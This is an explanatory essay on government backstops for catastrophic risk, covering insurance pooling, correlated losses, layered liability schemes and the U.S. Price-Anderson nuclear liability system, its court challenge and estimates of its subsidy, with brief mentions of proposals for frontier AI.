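# Government backstops for uninsurable catastrophes: nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and frontier AI

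## What makes a catastrophe uninsurable and what a government backstop does

A government backstop is a state's advance commitment to cover or limit losses beyond what private parties can pay. Several countries have one for terrorism, nuclear accidents or earthquakes. Proposals for a pandemic backstop in the United States failed after COVID-19, and lawyers and economists have since proposed one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time, which a handful of companies make. The case for these schemes begins with the claim that some losses are too large, too correlated or too hard to estimate for insurers to cover alone.

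### How pooling works

An insurer collects a small, certain payment from each of many customers and pays the few who suffer a loss. Kunreuther (1998), in *Insurability Conditions and the Supply of Coverage*, gives the example of a house worth $100,000 that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in any year. The expected loss is $100 a year, though each owner loses either the whole $100,000 or nothing. An insurer with 10,000 such houses can expect about ten fires a year. If the fires are independent, the chance of more than eighteen in a year is less than 1%.

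To pay claims in those bad years, when premiums fall short, the insurer needs capital, which is money its owners put up. *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?* (Cummins, 2005) gives the capital needed per policy as z × σ ÷ √N, assuming for simplicity that losses follow a bell curve. N is the number of policies, σ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy (the usual measure of spread), and z depends on how small a chance of insolvency the insurer will accept. For the house above, σ is about $3,160. At a 1 percent chance of insolvency, z is about 2.33, so the insurer needs about $74 of capital per house if it covers 10,000 houses and about $7 if it covers a million. The figure falls towards zero as N grows, so a big insurer of independent risks can charge little more than the expected loss plus its running costs.

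### Where pooling fails

House fires are mostly independent, but earthquake losses are correlated because one event strikes many policyholders at once. Kunreuther shows the difference with two policies, each with a 1-in-10 annual chance of a $100 loss. The insurer expects to pay $20 a year in either case, but it pays on both policies one year in ten if the losses are perfectly correlated, compared with one year in a hundred if they are independent.

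Adding more policies does not solve this problem. In Cummins's model, the capital needed per policy now levels off at z times the square root of the average covariance, which measures how much the losses on different policies move together. If the correlation between any two of the $100,000 houses is only 0.01, the insurer needs at least $735 of capital per house, however many houses it covers, against an expected loss of $100 per house.

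Insurers can spread some of this risk further by buying reinsurance, which pays part of their claims. A reinsurer can pool the risk of tornadoes in the American Midwest with the risk of tornadoes in Australia. Catastrophe bonds cover larger events, and their investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Cummins calls losses "cataclysmic" when they are too large even for the world's securities markets to spread in full. His example is a severe Tokyo earthquake, which modellers in 1995 expected to cost $2.1 to $3.3 trillion, or 44 to 70 percent of Japan's GDP.

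The size of the loss that insurers can cover depends on their capital, which changes over time. Cummins reports a late-1990s study which found that American insurers could have paid more than 90 percent of a $100 billion loss, but about 140 of them would have failed. They held about $400 billion of capital in 2004 and $1.3 trillion by mid-2026, according to Verisk's *U.S. P&C Insurers Post Strong Underwriting Gains Through First Half of 2026* (2026) for the later figure. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1*, reports an estimate by the broker Aon that reinsurers worldwide had a record $800 billion. These totals overstate what is available for any one disaster, because the same money also backs car, workplace and liability policies, and insurers that sold no cover in the affected area owe nothing there.

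Kunreuther sets two conditions for a risk to be insurable: the insurer can estimate how often the event will happen and how much it will cost, and the insurer can set a premium for each customer or class of customers. Fires meet both easily. For earthquakes, the historical record is too short to give a reliable average, so insurers rely on models from seismologists and engineers. Terrorism is even harder to estimate because attackers change their methods and governments keep much of the relevant information secret.

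Economists disagree about which of these obstacles matters most. Jaffee and Russell, in *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks*, mainly blame the difficulty of arranging enough capital to pay for a large loss. Jaffee, in *Commentary*, a 2006 reply to Cummins, is sceptical that the difficulty of estimating losses is a major obstacle, because insurers covered telecommunications satellites from the first launch, with no record to go on. Jaffee adds that diversification can make an insurer less safe when losses are extreme. An insurer that holds the whole of one risk might have a 1 percent chance of a loss that would ruin it. If half of that loss would also ruin it, swapping the holding for half-shares in two such risks nearly doubles its chance of ruin.

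Jaffee also points out that managers lose their jobs if a catastrophe bankrupts the firm, so they may avoid the risk even when shareholders with diversified portfolios could bear it. Edward Liddy, then president of Allstate, told the *Wall Street Journal* after Hurricane Katrina that insurance "is designed for those things that happen with great frequency", and that rare and very costly events were a matter for the federal government.

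Governments may also be part of the cause. Smetters and Torregrosa (2016), in *Financing Losses from Catastrophic Risks*, argue that several state and federal policies reduce the private capital available to cover catastrophes. Ben Collier, interviewed in Federal News Network's *Managing disaster risk has gotten so costly it may require government help* (2026), instead argues for a federal reinsurer, saying that reinsurers have trouble spreading the risk of American disasters as these grow. History partly supports both views. Jaffee notes that the United States had active private markets for hurricane, earthquake and terrorism cover around 1990, and that they shrank after particular disasters. "Uninsurable" therefore usually means that, at a given time, insurers charge more than buyers will pay or offer less cover than buyers need, and it is seldom a fixed property of a hazard.

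### What goes into the price

Apart from running costs, an insurance price covers the expected loss, the cost of holding capital, and a loading for uncertainty. Holding capital has a cost because insurers keep it in safe assets, which earn less than investors want. Underwriters, who set policy terms, add the loading when they do not trust the loss estimate.

Kunreuther reports a survey that measured this loading by asking underwriters to price cover for a factory against a severe earthquake. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the damage, underwriters charged 1.43 to 1.77 times as much as when experts agreed on both. The survey went to 896 underwriters, but each ratio rests on between 6 and 23 replies, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

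The table applies all this to the $100,000 house. It assumes 10,000 policies, investors who require an extra 10 percent a year on capital, and, in the last column, underwriters who raise the whole price by half.

| Part of the price | Independent fires | Correlated losses | Correlated losses, disputed odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of holding capital | $7 | $74 | $74 |
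| Loading for uncertainty | $0 | $0 | $87 |
| Price before running costs | $107 | $174 | $261 |

The best estimate of the expected loss is the same in every column. Real catastrophe prices can be much further above expected loss than those shown here. Cummins reports that the median return to investors above the market interest rate was 6.77 times the expected loss on catastrophe bonds from 1997 to early 2000. Prices also move with the supply of capital. At the mid-2026 renewals, buyers of American catastrophe reinsurance got risk-adjusted price cuts of 15 to 25 percent. Risk & Insurance's *Reinsurance Buyers Gain Pricing Power as Global Capital Hits Record $790 Billion* (2026) attributes the cuts to reinsurers' record capital.

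A state has an advantage in the second row. It can borrow after a disaster and repay from taxes over decades, so it need not keep capital idle beforehand, although taxpayers then carry the risk that shareholders would have charged for. It has no such advantage in the first row, so if a government charges less than $100 for this cover, someone other than the policyholder pays the difference.

### A layered programme

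Governments usually take only one layer of a risk, above the layers that private parties carry. For example, an explosion at a chemical plant might do $30 billion of damage to third parties in a country where forty companies run such plants and must all belong to an industry pool.

| Layer | Part of the loss | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | First $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | The plant's operator |
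| Private insurance | $0.5 to $2 billion | $1.5 billion | The operator's insurers and their reinsurers |
| Industry pool | $2 to $10 billion | $8 billion | All forty operators, $200 million each |
| Government layer | $10 to $25 billion | $15 billion | Taxpayers, at least at first |
| Above the last limit | $25 to $30 billion | $5 billion | Nobody has promised to |

The retention, or deductible, is the part of a loss that a firm or insurer bears itself before anyone else pays. A layer's attachment point is the loss at which that layer begins to pay, so the government layer here attaches at $10 billion. Each operator in the pool owes its $200 million payment, called a retrospective premium, only after an accident. The government may later get its $15 billion back through recoupment, a surcharge on policyholders in the following years.

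Who bears the last $5 billion depends on the law. If the operator remains liable, victims can pursue its other assets until it is bankrupt. If a statute caps its liability at $25 billion, victims are not compensated for the last $5 billion unless the legislature approves more money. Under the cap, the operator pays $700 million in total, a little over 2 percent of the damage.

Private insurers and the government can share a layer of losses. In Japan's earthquake scheme, as Cummins described it in 2005, private insurers paid all of the first 75 billion yen and split losses between that amount and about 1.08 trillion yen evenly with the government. The government paid 95 percent of the layer above that.

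### The forms a government can choose

The *Economic Report of the President* (2007) counted at least 135 American federal programmes with insurance-like benefits. The arrangements that matter for catastrophes take six forms, and many schemes combine two or three of them.

- A liability cap is a legal limit on what the responsible parties can be made to pay for one accident; victims bear the loss above it unless the state steps in.
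- Under an indemnity the state promises to meet a firm's liabilities, so victims can still claim in full but taxpayers pay in the firm's place.
- With government reinsurance, insurers pay the lower part of the claims and the state pays the upper part, as France does for natural disasters, with no limit and in return for a premium.
- In direct insurance the state itself sells the cover or stands behind it; premiums pay first and taxpayers meet any shortfall. Jaffee expected the federal flood programme to lose about $20 billion on Hurricane Katrina, nearly all of it a transfer from the Treasury.
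- A compensation fund pays victims directly, alongside lawsuits or in place of them, and the cost falls on whomever the legislature taxes or levies to fill it.
- In a rescue after the event, taxpayers pay on terms that politicians settle during the emergency.

Unlike the other arrangements, a rescue is not something anyone committed to beforehand. Strictly, it is what happens when there is no backstop. Yet a government that has promised nothing may still find it impossible to refuse a rescue. In *Solving Commitment Problems in Disaster Risk Finance*, Clarke and Wren-Lewis treat this as a commitment problem and argue that arranging the transfer of risk in advance can sometimes solve it.

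### Three hazards and one question

Each of these forms moves a loss away from someone who might have prevented it. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. For example, a factory owner with full fire cover might dismiss the night watchman. Insurers respond with deductibles, inspections and premiums that reflect each customer's precautions.

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the damage it could cause, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. In the standard example, from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), a person with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. That person also has little reason to buy full insurance, since seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A government can make insurance compulsory. The premium then turns the expected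 loss into regular payments made in advance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an article on AI developers (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks). But *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful the customer is, and weakens care when they cannot.

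Charity hazard means taking less care, or buying less insurance, because one expects the state to help after a disaster. For example, a family on a flood plain might go without flood cover because the government paid its neighbours after the last flood. Europe's 2002 floods exposed how little insurance people had, and governments paid out billions of euros afterwards. *Charity Hazard* (Raschky and Weck-Hannemann, 2007) offers charity hazard as one explanation for the low coverage. The evidence for it is weaker than the theory, and a study of German homeowners, *Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (2017), describes earlier empirical results as ambiguous.

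A statutory liability cap makes even a rich firm judgment-proof for damages above the cap. Free reinsurance can encourage insured parties to take more risk (moral hazard), and repeated rescues can lead people to forgo insurance because they expect aid (charity hazard). The test for each scheme is therefore whether the party that controls the risk pays more when its activity is more dangerous.

Private insurers have sometimes tied premiums to risk in simple ways. Kunreuther recounts that in 1865 the president of the Boston Manufacturers mutual inspected a textile mill and offered to renew its fire policy at the old rate if the owners added a pump, and at a higher rate if they did not. Jaffee wants governments to do the same by charging risk-based premiums, which rise and fall with each payer's expected loss. A flat fee does not vary with expected loss at all. Under a retention, the operator's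 expected payment rises with the chance of an accident, but once the damage exceeds the retention, a worse accident does not increase what the operator pays.

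## The Price-Anderson Act and nuclear accident liability in the United States

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation when a nuclear accident harms the American public. It originally capped liability and provided a federal indemnity. Congress later replaced the federal money for large reactors with payments from the operators. Some proposals for AI use the resulting system as a model.

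### Why Congress limited liability

Nuclear power was a government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In 1954 Congress let private companies own and run reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time. A consortium developed an experimental plant, but fear of lawsuits slowed further investment.

In March 1957 the commission published WASH-740, a study of the damage a major reactor accident could do. For the worst case at a reactor near a large city, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The scientists thought such an accident very unlikely, but they had no operating record from which to calculate the odds. Insurers offered $60 million of liability cover, less than 1 percent of the worst-case property damage.

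Equipment makers had particular reason to worry, because a utility would pay them once for a component, but accident victims might sue them years later for all the damage. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and component makers expressed "a categorical unwillingness to participate" without a limit on liability, as Chief Justice Warren Burger later put it. Firms already working on the government's own nuclear programme might also have withdrawn, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), which a group of such contractors commissioned.

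This testimony is the main evidence that the industry needed a cap, and it came from companies that would benefit from one. The claim is hard to test because the cap was in place before the first large commercial reactors opened. When people challenged the Act in court in the 1970s, its defenders argued that the government would have built reactors itself if private firms had refused. If so, the cap was necessary for private nuclear power, but perhaps not for nuclear power in general.

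### The original structure and the retreat of federal money

The 1957 Act required each operator of a large reactor to buy $60 million of insurance. The government promised to pay the next $500 million in return for a small annual fee, and Congress capped total liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. If an accident had caused $300 million of damage, insurers would have paid $60 million and taxpayers $240 million. Victims of a $7 billion accident would have received 8 cents for each dollar of damage unless Congress voted more.

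Congress then reduced the federal share in stages. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the present regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes them in detail. From 1965, each extra dollar of private insurance reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums, under which the operator of every large reactor in the country would owe up to $5 million per reactor if an accident exceeded the private insurance. The cap stayed at $560 million, so each new reactor in the pool reduced what taxpayers might have to pay.

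The federal layer disappeared in November 1982, when the commission licensed the eightieth large reactor. Eighty payments of $5 million came to $400 million, and private insurance by then covered the remaining $160 million of the $560 million cap.

| Year | Private insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | None | $500 million | $560 million |
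| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | None | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.76 billion | None | $16.26 billion |

This change benefited taxpayers, but inflation eroded the compensation available to potential victims. In 2019 prices, the $560 million cap fell 70 percent, from about $5 billion in 1957 to $1.48 billion in 1982. Congress addressed this in 1988 by raising the maximum retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor and linking it to inflation, which increased the cap from about $715 million to more than $7 billion.

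The Act has always had an expiry date, but it affects only new reactors, since existing ones stay covered for as long as they operate. Authority to cover new plants lapsed twice between 2002 and 2005. In a 2021 draft, Arceneaux and colleagues recommended a ten-year extension so that Congress could reconsider the scheme as reactor designs changed and old plants closed. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, to December 31, 2065.

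### What the operators would pay today

The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each plant site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in 2025. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of American insurance and reinsurance companies, is the only seller. Its average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site, or 0.3 percent of the sum insured.

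Above $500 million, the retrospective premiums begin. Each can reach about $158 million per reactor, and 95 reactors belong to the scheme: 94 in operation and one closed unit at San Onofre in California. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, a surcharge of up to 5 percent adds about $7.9 million per reactor. The total is therefore:

- Private insurance at the site of the accident: $500 million
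- Retrospective premiums: 95 × $158 million = $15.01 billion
- Surcharge: 95 × $7.9 million = $0.75 billion
- Total: $16.26 billion

Operators owe only the amount needed to cover the claims. If an accident led to $2 billion in claims, the private insurers would pay $500 million and operators would pay the remaining $1.5 billion, or about $15.8 million per reactor. A company with twenty reactors would owe about $316 million, and up to $3.3 billion if an accident reached the cap.

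The money would also arrive slowly. An operator must pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The whole industry would thus contribute about $2.3 billion a year and need seven years to pay in full. If victims' claims fell due sooner, the commission could ask Congress to advance the money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury. Later premiums would repay these advances with interest.

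The commission may also guarantee the premium of an operator that cannot pay on time, and may take a claim on the plant and its revenues to recover the money. Taxpayers could lose money if the operator went bankrupt. The yearly limit makes that less likely. Arceneaux and colleagues examined the accounts of selected operators and judged that they could afford assessments of $20 million to $50 million a year.

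Each reactor's maximum premium is the same wherever the accident happens. If a company with one reactor caused an accident that reached the cap, its insurers would pay $500 million and the company would pay about $166 million, or 1 percent of the total. Every other company with one reactor would pay the same $166 million. The operator that controls the risk therefore bears very little of the public's loss, though it would also lose its own plant.

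The private insurance layer has not kept up with inflation. Insurers offered $60 million of cover in 1960 ($518 million in 2019 prices) and $450 million in 2017 ($469 million). Arceneaux and colleagues list four obstacles for insurers, which are the size of a possible catastrophe, the lack of credible predictions, the small number of reactors and the small volume of premiums. Apart from the lack of predictions, these obstacles largely remain after sixty years of operation. Almost all the growth in cover since 1975 has come from operators' promises to pay after an accident.

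### What the law promises above the cap

For large reactors, the government has no standing obligation to pay claims above the cap. Instead, Congress has promised in section 2210(e) of the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* that if damage exceeds the cap, it "will thoroughly review the particular incident" and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation to the public for all public liability claims".

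Under the statute, the commission surveys the causes and extent of the damage and reports to Congress. Within 90 days after a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, suggestions for raising the money and at least one plan for compensating every valid claim in full. Special rules prevent a Senate committee from holding up the plan indefinitely and limit debate on the Senate floor to ten hours.

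Congress has not set aside money for such a plan or decided who would pay for it. It could use general taxes or levy a new charge on reactor operators, an option the statute expressly leaves open. It could also vote for less than full compensation, since one Congress cannot require a later one to spend money. Until Congress acted, victims would bear the losses above the cap.

Under section 2210(c), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission indemnifies a reactor operator only if it requires less than $560 million of cover from that operator. It now requires more than 27 times that amount for a large reactor, so the indemnity doesn't apply to large reactors. Descriptions of the Act are often unclear about this. For example, the Congressional Research Service writes that the commission indemnifies reactor operators against awards above the liability limit, but later explains that such payments would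 need congressional approval.

A severe accident could well exceed the cap. Operators model the consequences of accidents at their own plants when they apply to renew their licences. In the studies that Arceneaux and colleagues collected, off-site economic costs in the most extreme accident ranged from $6.05 billion at one plant to $56.8 billion at another. Today's two layers and the surcharge would cover the lower cost in full but leave about $40 billion of the higher one for Congress to consider.

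The limit applies to each "nuclear incident", which creates a further uncertainty for sites with several reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site. This figure counts the retrospective premiums three times, so every operator would owe almost $500 million per reactor. If a court decided that the three releases were a single incident, the limit would be $16.26 billion.

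### Small reactors and government contractors

The 1957 arrangement still applies to reactors with less than 100 megawatts of electric capacity, whose operators do not pay retrospective premiums. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government would pay the next $486 million. Total liability would be capped at $560 million, the same nominal limit as in 1957.

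Several modular reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts at one site count as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. The operator of six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million in total, compared with $995.6 million for six large reactors. These rules make it cheaper to introduce new designs, which have the shortest safety records.

The Energy Department must also cover the public liability of the private contractors that run its laboratories and nuclear weapons plants, up to $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. The contractors do not have to buy nuclear insurance, so taxpayers pay from the first dollar. The indemnity extends to subcontractors and suppliers, and it applies even to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Congress considered excluding both in 1988 but decided against it, and it also refused to let the government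 recover its payments from a contractor at fault.

Congress instead authorised the department to fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules, and contractors' staff can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations. Fines can deter carelessness before anyone is hurt, but they depend on inspectors finding violations. A non-profit contractor's fines also cannot exceed the fees it earns in the contract year.

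Payments under the contractor indemnity have so far been modest. By the 1988 renewal they totalled about $1.5 million, including $266,000 after a 1961 reactor accident in Idaho. The department later paid about $78 million to settle a lawsuit over Fernald, a uranium processing plant in Ohio. Brown concludes from this record that the system has worked well, but the record does not show whether contractors would have taken more care if they had borne some of the liability themselves.

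### Who is responsible and what victims must prove

Channelling assigns responsibility for an accident to one party, usually the operator. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, victims can hold only the operator liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that American law channels the payment but leaves ordinary state law in place. A victim can still sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance and the retrospective premiums cover the manufacturer's liability as well as the operator's.

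This spares victims a long dispute over which company was at fault, and it answered the objection suppliers raised in 1957. But a supplier also does not pay for harm that its defective part causes to the public, so the operator has to discourage such defects through contracts and inspections. Victims cannot collect from ordinary insurance instead, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

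Congress added a further protection for victims in 1966. Defendants lose most of their usual defences if the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". This means a substantial release of radiation beyond the site that has caused, or will probably cause, substantial damage off-site. Defendants then cannot argue that they took reasonable care, that the victim was careless or that they are immune as a charity or public body. They also cannot argue that a claim is too late if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause.

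Victims must still prove that they suffered an injury or loss, how much it cost, and that the radiation caused it. Causation can be very difficult to prove for a cancer that appears decades later and has many possible causes. The waiver matters less than it did in 1966, because almost all states have since adopted strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault. The commission has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and decided in 1980 that the accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify.

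When claims may exceed the cap, a federal court also controls the order of payment. No more than 15 percent of the available money can be paid out without the court's approval, which normally requires a plan for distributing the rest. The plan must reserve money for injuries that have not yet appeared. Otherwise, people whose houses were contaminated might use up the fund before people with slow-growing cancers knew they had a claim.

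### The constitutional challenge

In 1973 an environmental group, a labour union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina sued the federal regulator and Duke Power, the company building the plants. They argued that the Act's cap on liability deprived them of property without due process of law.

In 1977, a federal district court found that the Act's $560 million limit on liability had no rational relation to the possible damage, that the cap encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and that victims received nothing in return for losing their right to full damages. It also found that the Act unfairly placed the cost of nuclear power on the people an accident would injure, while all of society benefited.

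The U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.* (1978). Burger wrote the opinion for a majority of six. The other three justices agreed with the result but objected to the court ruling on the constitutional question.

Burger conceded that any cap would be arbitrary because nobody could estimate the risk well. He held that Congress could still choose one, given how unlikely damage above the cap was and Congress's promise to act if it happened. Official estimates at the time did not show that $560 million was enough. The Rasmussen Report, a federal study that supporters of the 1975 renewal relied on, forecast $1.7 billion of damage from a major accident at a small plant, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (2011). The court's reasoning therefore depended heavily on Congress's promise to act, which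 committed no money.

The court also held that the fund, the waiver of defences and the promise of further action were together "a fair and reasonable substitute" for the claim victims would have had without the Act. That claim was uncertain because victims would have had to prove their case against a utility that might run out of money early in the litigation. This reasoning is strongest for a company with few assets, which could not have paid the damages anyway. For a large company with other businesses, the cap protects money that victims could otherwise have reached.

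Burger rejected the argument about safety for two reasons. The cap did not change the government's licensing process, and an accident would threaten the utility with heavy losses and possibly bankruptcy. Both are incentives to avoid an accident, but neither grows much with the harm to the public, because a utility loses its reactor no matter how many people the radiation reaches. An operator therefore has less financial reason to spend on measures that would only reduce the damage outside the plant, such as a stronger containment building, unless the regulator requires them.

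### Three Mile Island

The Act's largest test so far came nine months after the judgment, on March 28, 1979, when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Little radiation escaped, and Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable health effects among workers or the public.

The insurers had money available for pregnant women and families with young children living nearby by the time the governor advised them to leave. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not use, and some did. The insurers also compensated more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over local economic losses.

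The lawsuits lasted until 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million ($42 million in compensation and $29 million in expenses). This was about half of the $140 million of private insurance available at the time of the accident, so other operators paid no retrospective premiums. No American accident since has triggered those premiums either. Three Mile Island is good evidence that the first layer can pay small claims quickly, but nobody has yet had to collect the $15 billion layer above it.

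The accident fitted Burger's prediction that the utility would suffer most. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid for harm to the public. The commission then became concerned that an operator might be unable to afford such a clean-up, and now requires at least $1.06 billion of on-site property insurance at each reactor site. The ratio would be very different if the containment failed and the surrounding area became uninhabitable.

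### Shared exposure and peer inspection

Retrospective premiums give each operator a reason to care about safety at plants it does not own, since an accident at any of them could cost it up to $166 million for each reactor it operates. Three private bodies help manage this shared risk.

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect the plants it covers and recommend improvements. It pays the first $500 million of claims, so it has its own money at risk. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, covers damage to the plants themselves and also inspects them. Its members share the cost of one another's accidents.

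The third body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants but does not insure them. The utilities founded it in December 1979, after a presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. Its teams visit each plant about every two years and rate its performance. They include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognise poor practice even when it complies with the regulations. The institute keeps the ratings confidential but discusses them with the companies' chief executives, which puts pressure on the managers of a weak plant.

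The mutual also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more every year, before any accident happens. This is close to the risk-based premium that economists recommend, but the insurance covers the owner's property, not the harm an accident could do to the public.

Operators probably set up peer inspection more because they feared a nationwide shutdown than because they shared liability. They had been liable for retrospective premiums since the 1975 amendments, yet they founded the institute only after Three Mile Island. Under the Act, another company's accident could then cost them at most $5 million per reactor. They had much more to lose if a second accident led the public or the regulator to close every plant in the country. The far larger premiums introduced in 1988 strengthened an existing inspection system.

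## Estimates of the subsidy in the nuclear liability cap

The Price-Anderson cap saves reactor operators money every year, because they do not have to insure against damage above it. Economists call this saving an implicit subsidy, since the government makes no payment in a normal year. Published estimates for an American reactor range from about $600,000 to $60 million a year, and some foreign calculations imply far more.

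### What the subsidy measures

The usual measure is the expected loss above the cap. For each possible accident, one multiplies its annual probability by the damage in excess of the cap, and then adds up the results:

subsidy = Σ p × (D − C), for all accidents in which D is greater than C

If only one kind of severe accident is possible, the subsidy per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) is p × (D − C), where p is the probability of the accident in one year at one reactor, D is the damage to the public and C is the cap. If the accident would do $100 billion of damage and the cap is about $16 billion, $84 billion remains uncovered. The subsidy is then $840,000 per reactor-year if the annual chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, and $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

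| Damage | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $34,000 | $340,000 | $3.4 million |
| $100 billion | $84,000 | $840,000 | $8.4 million |
| $500 billion | $484,000 | $4.8 million | $48.4 million |

The exact level of the cap matters much less for very large accidents. Because operators would pay their retrospective premiums over several years, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, discounted them in *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies*. At a high discount rate of 12 percent, it valued the $12.7 billion then available at only $8.5 billion. The same percentage reduction today would lower the effective cap to about $11 billion. That would raise the $840,000 in the example by only 6 percent but more than double the subsidy for a $20 billion accident.

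A private insurer would charge much more than the expected loss for the same cover, because it would add the cost of capital and a loading for uncertainty. If investors put up $84 billion to cover one accident anywhere in the country and wanted just 1 percent a year for the risk, they would charge $840 million a year, or $8.8 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme. This is more than ten times the expected loss at odds of 1 in 100,000. The $84 billion is also over a tenth of the capital that reinsurers hold worldwide, so cover on this scale might not be available at any price.

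The public may also value protection from a catastrophe at more than the expected loss. The Dutch consultancy CE Delft estimated the uninsured risk of a nuclear plant at several million euros a year, but found that an allowance for risk aversion could make the estimate dozens of times higher. It added that very little is known about how large this allowance should be.

### Inferring the odds from insurance premiums

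No country has had enough severe accidents to give a reliable value for p. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to infer it from the premiums that insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover. Their method has three steps:

1. Deduct the insurer's costs and profit from the premium. What remains should equal the expected payout on the insured layer.
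2. Take an official estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident.
3. Fit a curve relating damage to probability so that it agrees with both numbers as closely as possible, and use it to calculate the expected damage above the cap.

One estimate of the subsidy is $60 million per reactor-year under the old $560 million cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

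Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on the article, found a mistake in the first step. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the policy paid only for accidents whose total damage was between $1 million and $160 million. It actually paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. Part of the premium therefore covers large accidents, so fewer accidents are needed to explain it. The correction cut the estimates to $13.3 million before the 1988 change and $2.3 million after it.

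The corrected figures still depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Heyes and Liston-Heyes's *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) gives the two American inputs: an expected payout of $280,000 a year on the insured layer, and an 8-in-10-million annual chance of damage above $10 billion. At that probability, each $10 billion of damage adds only $8,000 a year to the expected loss. A $100 billion accident would add $80,000 a year, so almost all of the $2.3 million comes from the shape of the curve.

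The problem is clearer in their estimates for a Canadian reactor, which covered ten scenarios with worst-case damage from C$1 billion to C$100 billion and odds of 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000. The subsidy ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year in 1995 prices. When the worst case was a C$10 billion accident, making it ten times as likely raised the subsidy by only 11 percent, from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million.

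A C$10 billion accident with a 1-in-a-million chance each year has an expected cost of C$10,000 a year, about a thousandth of what the curve produced. The results look as though the odds implied by the ordinary premium also applied to the worst accident. The insurer's expected payout was C$87,500 a year on C$75 million of cover, equivalent to a total loss about once in 860 years. At those odds, a C$10 billion accident has an expected cost of C$11.7 million a year, close to the reported expected damage before the insurer's costs are added.

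In the magazine *Regulation* in 2002, Anthony Heyes disowned the precision of this work, calling both American estimates "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes thought no such person existed, and described the situation as "symmetric ignorance".

Despite this, the original estimate stayed in use. Heyes had restated it as up to $33 million in 2001 dollars, which suggests that the original $22 million was in prices of about 1988. *Diverting indirect subsidies from the nuclear industry to the photovoltaic industry* (Zelenika-Zovko and Pearce, 2011) compared the nuclear subsidy with equivalent support for solar manufacturers. According to Inter Press Service, it used a figure of about $33 million per plant per year. The paper reviewed existing subsidy figures, so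 this is very probably the uncorrected 1990 estimate and should not count as separate evidence.

Another error enlarged the estimates per unit of electricity. In *Regulation*, Heyes wrote that the corrected analysis implied a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so an annual subsidy of $2.3 million comes to 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. The Union of Concerned Scientists relied on Heyes's article when it adopted a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents. The top of that range would mean a subsidy of almost $200 million a year for a reactor of this size, which none of the American estimates in dollars supports.

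### Estimates from engineering studies

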